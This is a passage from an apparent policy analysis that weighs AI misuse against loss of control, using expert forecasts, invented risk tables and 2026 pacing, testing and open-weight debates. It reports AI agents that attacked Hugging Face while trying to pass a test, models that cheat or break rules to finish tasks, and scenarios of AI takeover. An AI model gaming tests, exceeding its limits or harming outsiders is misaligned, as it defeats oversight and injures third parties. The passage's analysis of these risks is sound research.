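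One objection is that later lives should count for less. Discounted at 1% a year, all future births are equivalent to 13 billion people today. Adding the 8 billion people alive now, extinction counts as 21 billion lives instead of trillions. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it values one person today above 20,000 people a thousand years from now, only because of when they live. Another reason to discount, which does not treat later people as less important, is that something else may end humanity first. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, the expected number of future births is about 130 billion, which is still large but only a thousandth of the 130 trillion.

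Others distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge stake. With 130 trillion lives at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in a trillion would be worth 130 expected lives, more than rescuing 100 people from a fire. Nobody can estimate a change that small, and a government that relied on such calculations could justify almost anything. This is a good objection when the probabilities are very small, but a 1% or 10% risk of extinction is not very small. It has more force against claims about a single policy, because an export rule or a subsidy might change the risk by an amount nobody can distinguish from zero, or in a direction nobody can predict.

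A third group holds that governments owe much more to people who exist than to people who might. On this view extinction is still 8 billion deaths, or 8,000 times a disaster that kills a million, so the priority on preventing it does not depend on future generations. But the view does shorten the delay in AI development that would be justified. Suppose a pause postponed medical advances that would save 5 million lives a year. If the pause cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million expected lives among people alive today, which would justify a pause of up to 16 years. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer pause.

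### Whether misuse could end civilization

These arguments make loss of control the greater concern only if misuse cannot be just as irreversible. Biorisk experts and superforecasters disagree about that. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from biological causes than the experts did. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the two groups were closest on natural pathogens, with estimates of 1% and 0.85% for a catastrophe. They differed more on pathogens that people make or release.

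A virus is poorly suited to killing everyone because it does not seek out survivors, and people on remote islands or behind closed borders might escape it. A misaligned superintelligence could keep working against whoever was left. An attacker could overcome some of these limits by releasing several pathogens at once. If a pandemic kept enough people away from power plants and farms, the loss of power and food could also kill many more people than the disease itself.

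Permanent dictatorship may be the more plausible way for misuse to cause irreversible harm. Past dictatorships ended when the ruler died, the army lost a war, or soldiers and officials stopped obeying. AI systems that monitor everyone and never refuse an order would prevent some of those endings. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before, so that figure is not the chance of permanent dictatorship, but AI might make recovery harder.

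Misuse can also cause loss of control directly. A person who releases an AI agent with instructions to spread and do damage may be unable to stop it.

S_M, the average harm from a misuse catastrophe, depends heavily on the rare worst case. Suppose 99 of every 100 misuse catastrophes kill a million people and the hundredth kills everyone. The average is then about 81 million deaths, of which the hundredth case contributes 80 million. A government that sets S_M by picturing a typical attack could underestimate it by a factor of about 80.

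### Reversibility

A government would survive most misuse disasters and could then tighten access, screen DNA orders and prosecute the attackers, but it could do none of this after a complete loss of control. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from losing control to exceed anything a state could gain by winning the race, partly because no country could reverse it.

Reversibility matters most when a government does not know whether its policy is right. Suppose two policies each have a 10% chance of being a mistake, and either mistake would do the same harm each year. If voters can correct the first after two years but nobody can correct the second for 50, the second has 25 times the expected harm.

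But a harm and the decision that leads to it can differ in how reversible they are. A government can recover from most cyberattacks, but a developer cannot take back the weights that attackers used. In a gradual loss of control, by contrast, each step is easy to reverse until no one is left who can do the work. Precautions can become permanent too. An agency strong enough to inspect every data center in the world would be hard to abolish, and someone might use its powers for other purposes.

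### Timing

Misuse is already happening, and attackers need no new breakthrough to do more of it. Estimates for loss of control are spread over a longer period. Assuming rapid progress, with AI equaling the best humans by 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

But forecasters have tended to expect AI capabilities later than they arrived. The virology result came at least five years before most participants in the epidemic study expected it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by about 2047. If that date is also too late, estimates of loss of control that depend on it are too late as well.

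The earlier danger does not always deserve attention first, because some precautions take longer than others. If rules for screening DNA orders take two years to write and enforce, a government that fears an attack next year is already late. If a reliable alignment method takes eight years to develop and the danger is ten years away, researchers have two years to spare. If the danger is five years away, they should have begun three years ago, and it makes sense to slow AI development to give them time.

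### How much extra effort would help

Experts think precautions could prevent most of the epidemic risk that AI might add. Williams and colleagues asked them to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize influenza. Their median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic rose from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.25%. With two measures in place, it fell to 0.4%, which cancels about 90% of the increase. Developers would keep the leading models' weights private and protect the models against attempts to get around refusals, and major economies would require companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. The safeguards on models depend on keeping capable models closed, but open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Screening would still work against someone with an open-weight model, because the attacker has to obtain the DNA somewhere.

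Loss of control has no comparable estimate, since nobody can test an alignment method on a system more capable than any that exists. The closest is the comparison by Saeri and colleagues, who also asked experts what would happen if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The average estimate fell by a little under half for both weapons and cyberattacks (from 21% to 12%) and misalignment (from about 17% to 9%). For competition between developers, it fell by more than half, from about 17% to 7%, which may mean that experts consider racing somewhat easier to fix than its consequences.

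These reductions are weak evidence about what works, because each expert had to imagine the precautions, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask about particular measures or their costs. They also note that a high estimate has more room to fall.

A government would ideally compare how much harm each additional dollar prevents. Suppose $1 billion a year could buy the full reduction in epidemic risk, from 1.25% to 0.4%. At 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, that would save about 12,000 expected lives a year. The same money spent on alignment research would save 80,000 if it lowered the annual risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. However, an official could check within a few years whether companies were screening DNA orders, but might never learn whether the alignment research had made any difference. A sensible budget would fund both and favor measures that reduce both risks,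 such as monitoring and better security.

### Small incidents and worst cases

Misuse leaves a long record of small cases. If every tenfold increase in damage makes an attack ten times rarer, 1,000 attacks a year that each cost at least $1 million would imply about one a year costing at least $1 billion and one every thousand years costing at least $1 trillion. But nobody has observed an attack at the top of that range, and the pattern could break below that level. Damage might level off because companies disconnect their computers, or it might jump because one attack reaches a widely used supplier. Records of stolen customer data also can't be used to estimate the risk from engineered viruses.

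The case for taking loss of control seriously rests on theory and a few incidents, mainly those of July 2026. The incidents do not show how a much more capable system would behave or whether people could still stop it. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about risks like misalignment, which have no historical base rate, than about risks like cybercrime.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Ten years without one would rule out only an annual risk above 26%, at 95% confidence. If the risk depends on capability, years with weaker models are even weaker evidence about the next ten. This applies equally to an AI-enabled pandemic and an AI takeover, so the fact that misuse has a longer record and loss of control has none is no reason to assume that misuse has the larger worst case or that the worst case for loss of control is imaginary.

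### Who gives more weight to which risk

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives most weight to loss of control. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), argues that avoiding extinction requires halting the race, with every relevant company and government taking part. Someone who expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone would see little value in a policy that prevents misuse but lets the race continue. The proposal describes a broad consensus that misaligned AI is a significant catastrophic threat, but some of its evidence is not specific to misalignment. It quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of civilization-scale disaster, and either figure could include misuse.

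In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. They prefer to make society more resilient to many kinds of harm. Their criticism of the estimates is fair, but a government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it. Spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or nothing can reduce it.

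Amodei gives substantial weight to both misuse and loss of control. He wants to slow frontier AI development mainly because he fears misalignment, and to keep advanced chips from China mainly because he fears misuse by an authoritarian government. The two aims are compatible as long as the United States stays far enough ahead of China to slow down.

In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who writes in a personal capacity, doubts that a single cause will be to blame if AI goes badly. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the long run, but is less sure about biology. He cannot rule out an AI takeover but thinks it has become less likely, because current models show what he calls "bounded misalignment". They may cheat at a task or break rules to finish it, but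 they do not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal, so one AI system can monitor another without the two conspiring.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description, since they were trying to pass a test. Their attack also shows that bounded misalignment can harm outsiders. Barak thinks such misalignment could be extremely harmful once AI systems build their successors, because it will then either grow or shrink with each generation. After ten generations, about a tenth of it would be left if it shrank by 20% each time, compared with about six times as much if it grew by 20%. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, and thinks this will take investment and good execution more than new discoveries.

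Barak is particularly worried that a few people could use AI to take power, so he also worries about precautions that restrict advanced AI to a chosen few. But his best guess for how things would go wrong is a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine. He compares it to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, and data center construction slows. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only laboratories and security services have the best AI. China gives up open models and starts a secret program of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and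 strikes first.

Any one such story is unlikely. If it had six steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, it would come true less than 2% of the time. But many such stories are possible, and adding up the two risks separately misses them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI-enabled attack that kills 10,000 people, and the reaction to it would set off a secret race that raises the chance of a fatal loss of control from 2% to 4%. The attack itself accounts for 1,000 expected deaths and the race that follows accounts for 16 million. A government that counted only the victims of the attack would therefore put far too little effort into preventing it or planning a calmer response.

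## Comparing two national strategies step by step

To compare an adoption-first strategy with a frontier-first one, a government needs to estimate how likely each kind of catastrophe is under each strategy. The figures in this table are invented. They cover the next ten years and follow the mapping.

| | Misuse catastrophe | Loss-of-control catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption-first | 6% | 1% |
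| Frontier-first | 2% | 4% |

The rows add up to 7% and 6%, so frontier-first looks slightly safer. But adding them assumes that the two catastrophes are equally bad. A country that chooses adoption-first accepts four more percentage points of misuse risk and avoids three points of loss-of-control risk. The two strategies do equal expected harm when loss of control is worse than misuse by a factor of

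(6 − 2) / (4 − 1) ≈ 1.3

If a loss-of-control catastrophe is on average more than about 1.3 times as bad as a misuse catastrophe, adoption-first is safer.

### Adding the cross-effects

The 1% figure for adoption-first leaves out any effect of diffusion on loss-of-control risk. For example, thousands of companies might run agents that nobody watches, or foreign sales might fund a frontier developer that the government never planned to have. If these effects raise the figure to 3%, adoption-first avoids only one point of loss-of-control risk, and the break-even rises to 4. If they raise it above 4%, adoption-first is worse on both risks, whatever their relative severity.

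The 2% for frontier-first is incomplete too, because racing can shorten the time defenders have and put great power in the winner's hands.

| What the estimates include | Adoption-first: misuse, loss of control | Frontier-first: misuse, loss of control | Adoption-first is safer if loss of control is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mapping alone | 6%, 1% | 2%, 4% | More than 1.3 |
| Diffusion adds 2 points to loss of control | 6%, 3% | 2%, 4% | More than 4 |
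| Diffusion adds 4 points to loss of control | 6%, 5% | 2%, 4% | Never |
| Racing adds 3 points to misuse | 6%, 1% | 5%, 4% | More than 0.33 |
| Diffusion adds 2 points and racing adds 3 | 6%, 3% | 5%, 4% | More than 1 |

The cross-effects move the break-even point in opposite directions, so an adviser who includes only one of them could end up further from the right answer than one who ignores both.

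### When loss of control is far worse

Suppose loss of control is 200 times as bad as misuse. Four percentage points of misuse risk then add as much expected harm as 0.02 points of loss-of-control risk. Adoption-first is safer than frontier-first if its loss-of-control risk is below 3.98%, and less safe if that risk is higher. The difference in misuse risk affects which strategy is safer only when adoption-first's loss-of-control risk is between 3.98% and 4%. Even if the gap in misuse risk were 20 points instead of four, that range would be only 0.1 points wide.

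With a ratio that high, the choice depends almost entirely on which strategy has the lower risk of losing control. The mapping assumes an answer, but the evidence on unsupervised agents and on model weights that nobody can recall does not settle which strategy that is.

The right ratio depends on what share of misuse catastrophes would be as bad as extinction. If loss of control meant extinction and one misuse catastrophe in 100 also killed everyone, the ratio would be about 100. If one in ten were as bad as extinction, perhaps because it led to a permanent dictatorship, the ratio would be at most 10, and the misuse figures would matter whenever the adoption-first strategy's loss-of-control risk was between 3.6% and 4%.

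A government that is unsure which strategy has the higher loss-of-control risk should use its average estimate, not its most likely one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that adoption-first lowers the risk by one point and a 30% chance that it raises it by four. Adoption-first is then probably safer, but on average it raises the risk by half a point.

### The ratings by Barnett and Scher

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher compared four possible futures by rating their risks as low, mid or high. In the first, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development (an "off switch") and then agree to a halt that could last decades. In the second, a US national project, the government races to build the most advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In the third, a light-touch world that resembles the present, private companies develop AI with little regulation. In the fourth, countries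 keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, as under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

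The national project is close to a frontier-first strategy, and its high loss-of-control and low misuse ratings fit the mapping. But companies in the light-touch world race as well as spread their models, so it is not an example of an adoption-first strategy. None of the four futures includes a country that spreads AI widely without racing, so the ratings are not enough to decide between adoption-first and frontier-first.

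The national project looks better than the light-touch world if only loss of control and misuse count, but it is worse on war and lock-in. The threat of sabotage is at least as good as the national project in every column.

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments, and follow mainly from their general descriptions of the four futures. They think people will lose control by default if they build superintelligence soon, so a reader who finds alignment more tractable would rate the national project and the light-touch world differently. The paper presents the views of MIRI's governance team, which favors a halt. The low ratings for a halt seem to depend on it working, although Barnett and Scher acknowledge that it would be hard to implement. A government would have to consider how likely an attempt is to fail, and what would happen if it did.

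### Why real strategies mix the two aims

No large country is likely to pursue one aim and neglect the other. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five contests between the United States and China. Four are to invent the best AI, use it in their armed forces, use it across their economies and supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both should avoid. Kahl and Mitre want the US government to ensure AI laboratories have enough computing power and to subsidize AI in factories, which combines the frontier-first and adoption-first strategies. They think hurried competition makes misuse, accidental military escalation and loss of control more likely, so they reject the half of the mapping that links racing to loss of control alone.

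Jackson uses the same five contests but judges success by net benefit, meaning AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. For example, a country that gains $500 billion a year from AI and loses $300 billion to such incidents does worse than one that gains $350 billion and loses $50 billion. The second country could pull ahead even if it adopted AI later. Many companies do not seem ready to compete on net benefit. Jackson cites a 2026 survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

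The aims also support each other. Companies adopt AI faster when the models are good, and their payments fund the next model.

### Pace, access and safeguards

A government can make better decisions if it replaces the two labels with three choices:

- **Pace:** how quickly the leading developers make their systems more capable.
- **Access:** who can use, alter or copy a system of a given capability.
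- **Safeguards:** which precautions are in place, from alignment tests and guarded weights to checks on DNA orders.

Two open letters from July 2026 show that the pace of AI development and access to models are separate issues. On July 24, technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models. Four days later, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) lists OpenAI as a signatory of the first letter and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as a signatory of the second. These positions are compatible because someone can want the best systems to improve slowly and still want everyone to be able to download last year's models.

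Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country develops AI as fast as it can, publishes the weights and takes few precautions. Its risks are 6% for misuse and 4% for loss of control. Slowing down cuts the loss-of-control risk by half and the misuse risk by a quarter. Keeping the weights of the most capable models private halves the misuse risk. Better safeguards cut both risks by a third. If the country does all three and the effects multiply, misuse falls to 1.5% and loss of control to about 1.3%. A government that considered only frontier-first and adoption-first would miss this combination, which is safer on both counts than frontier-first, and also safer than adoption-first if that strategy's loss-of-control risk is 3%.

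Amodei puts most weight on safeguards. He argues that the risk of misuse depends on the protections a developer builds and tests, and that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects the system and whether it is willing to hold the system back. He thinks the right choices can make both risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company heading for superintelligence. Anyone who shares that view has to rely more on pace.

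### What each measure does to both risks

| Measure | Misuse risk | Loss-of-control risk | Cuts both or trades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower pace, checked by outside evaluators | Lower, because defenders have longer to prepare | Lower, because developers have longer to align and check models | Cuts both |
| Mandatory tests of open and closed models | Lower | Lower, if the tests start before internal use | Cuts both |
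| Staged access | Lower while defenders repair weaknesses | Slightly lower, because the developer can still withdraw the model | Cuts both, but mainly misuse |
| DNA synthesis screening | Lower for biological attacks | Almost unchanged | Cuts misuse without a trade |
| Chip controls against a rival | Lower, especially for misuse by the rival state | Lower if the leader uses its lead to slow down, higher if controls intensify the race | Can trade |
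| Bans on open weights | Lower only if attackers have no equally good alternative | Unclear: fewer copies beyond recall, but fewer outside researchers | Can trade |

#### Pacing

Amodei's September plan starts with outside evaluators inside each frontier company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. His November essay turns this plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists its main elements, including a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Companies would also have to stop training or deploying models above certain capability levels until their safety and security had improved to match.

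Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Suppose a new model lets a company do research 1.5 times as fast as the old one, and developing the next model takes 90 days at the faster speed. During the wait, the company uses the old model and does a third less research each day than it could with the new one. A 14-day wait then delays the next model by about five days, and a 75-day wait delays it by 25. If the new model tripled the speed of research, the delays would be about nine and 50 days. The rule therefore causes the longest delays when AI is speeding up its own development the most, which is when a delay is most valuable.

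Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which gives it more time to work on alignment and security. Parekh reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that the company calling for a slower race is currently winning it. Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait gives this objection some support, because it is much shorter than the wait the company's chief executive thinks the law should require. BNN Bloomberg attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A law that bound every company would remove much of that pressure.

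AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several ways to write such a law. The simplest would pause all improvement of frontier models. A milder version would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for serving customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares. Publication matters because auditors cannot easily tell safety research from capability research, and a company has less reason to disguise capability research as safety work if its rivals can read the results.

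The rule would both slow the pace and widen access. A company that now uses 40% of its computing power for customers would have to use 75% more computing power for them than it does now. Widening access this way is safer than publishing weights because the company can still monitor its customers, but some of the new customers could be attackers. If the rule required only more safety research, companies might feel safer and speed up. The limit on capability work addresses this weakness.

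Another option is to limit risk directly. The AI Futures Project supposes, as an example, that a rush from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover. It estimates that regulation could cut this chance to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, a 40% chance over that period means an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

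A limit on monthly risk has to become stricter as the period gets longer, or the law needs a limit on total risk. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk is 42%, assuming the risks are independent. If slower development stretches the period to 30 months at the same monthly limit, the combined risk is 60%. Companies would also press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing power are a cruder measure, but auditors can check them more objectively.

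#### Testing before release

The tests that Amodei wants the law to require cover both misuse and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists four test areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In his statement published by Anthropic, Amodei proposes testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and using the results to determine whether open models are more dangerous.

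An open-weight model needs a harder test, because the tester has to try removing its safeguards, as users will, and nobody can recall the weights if releasing them turns out to be a mistake.

Testing before release comes too late for many loss-of-control risks. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage in July 2026, so a test before release would have missed it. Amodei's outline for legislation deals with this by requiring risk assessments when a company starts training a model or using it internally, and by letting testers block training as well as release.

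Most American testing is still voluntary. In May 2026, the Commerce Department reached agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a voluntary framework that followed a White House meeting in August. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that September's accord, also voluntary, covers board oversight as well.

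A mandatory test can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposal under which the government's AI testing center, CAISI, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model untested if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose five companies each release six models a year and CAISI can evaluate 20 in time. The companies would then release ten models untested, and they could release the other 20 whatever the results.

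#### Staged access and DNA screening

With staged access, a developer lets selected users try a model before everyone else, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. The Next Web describes this as an alternative to publishing weights, since the users never receive a copy. Staged access gives defenders a head start but does little about what the model might do inside the developer's network. If wider access never follows, it also leaves a few companies with much power.

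Screening DNA orders does not slow AI development or keep useful models from anyone, so it requires no trade-off between the two risks. But it needs to cover almost every supplier, because if 95% screen orders, a determined attacker will look for one of the other 5%.

#### Chip controls

Amodei calls chip controls the most direct defense against an authoritarian government with the world's best AI, because he thinks China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Chip controls also make it harder for Chinese developers to train the strong open-weight models that other attackers might use. Mowshowitz lists MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that Amodei supports.

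The effect of controls on loss-of-control risk depends partly on whether American companies would use a larger lead to slow down. Controls could also make China less willing to cooperate, and Amodei says safety testing has to be global to be effective.

Suppose chip controls cut the risk of misuse by a rival state by one percentage point but lower the chance of an international pacing agreement from 30% to 20%. If the agreement would cut loss-of-control risk by five points, the controls raise that risk by half a point on average. They are worth having unless loss of control is more than twice as bad as the misuse they prevent. It could easily be more than twice as bad as an ordinary cyberattack, but perhaps not more than twice as bad as a permanent dictatorship.

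### Open weights and the industry's case

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The White House's science adviser said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly distilled American models, and technology companies feared that the government would ban open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, is their reply. Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organizations eventually signed it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not.

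The letter's economic argument is that factories, hospitals and small businesses can adapt an open-weight model to their needs without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices. They keep control of their data and do not depend on one supplier. Competition then lowers prices and spreads the gains.

On safety, the letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights. But the signatories argue that closed models can also fail, and that outsiders may not notice. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws, and defenders can use models comparable to their attackers'. The letter also defends distillation as a common technique, but accepts targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

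Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they would profit from the policy they recommend. Their economic case is still strong, and Amodei accepts much of it. But he doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. Security experts cited by CyberScoop similarly warn that low-level criminals who lacked the skills for serious attacks could be among those who benefit most.

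The letter's remedy is also hard to reconcile with its concession. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but nobody can recall released weights after harm occurs. That approach is reasonable for small, frequent harms, which leave time to learn. For a possible pandemic, the evidence has to come from tests before release, as Amodei proposes.

A ban, however, would be a poor substitute for such tests. Amodei thinks a government ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals could still download them. It would also hurt many legitimate users, and the head of a trade group for startups called it an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

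If the government instead stopped American developers from publishing weights, attackers would still have the best Chinese open-weight models, which are closer to the frontier than the best American ones. An international limit on publishing the most dangerous models could reduce misuse much more, but it would need China's agreement.

### Common errors

One error is to judge a policy by only one of the two risks. Suppose a country moves all its frontier work into a secret government project. Misuse risk falls from 6% to 4% because fewer models spread, but loss-of-control risk rises from 1% to 1.5% because outsiders can no longer check the work. An official responsible for preventing terrorism would report that the policy had cut misuse risk by a third. But if loss of control is 100 times as bad as misuse, the policy has raised total expected harm by about 45%.

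Another is to assume that a country's decisions won't affect what its rival does. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so they would slow down too. If the lead is six months and China would need a year to close it, a six-week American halt would shorten the lead by three weeks rather than six.

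The rival's response can also change the worked comparison. Suppose the original 1% and 4% cover only the country's own developers, and a rival's developers add 3% if the country chooses adoption-first. If frontier-first provokes the rival to race and its share rises to 5%, the strategies differ by five points of loss-of-control risk, and the break-even falls from 1.3 to 0.8. If frontier-first instead persuades the rival that it cannot win, and its share falls to 1%, the difference is one point and the break-even is 4. Leaving the rival out of the comparison in effect assumes that its share stays at 3% under either strategy.

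It is easiest to double count when adding up separate effects. Suppose the 6% misuse risk under adoption-first already includes two percentage points from models that foreign sales helped to pay for. If an adviser then adds those two points again for "faster frontier development", the total becomes 8% and the break-even rises from 1.3 to 2, although the strategy hasn't changed. The adviser can avoid this by estimating the total risk under each complete strategy and using the separate effects only to check that total.

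A comparison can also double count the benefits of precautions. If DNA screening and a model's safeguards would each stop half of all biological attacks, together they would stop three-quarters when they work independently, but only half when they stop the same attackers. Adding the two halves would therefore overstate the protection. Amateurs may well fail to get past either, while a trained biologist who can get around a model's refusals may also know how to disguise a DNA order.
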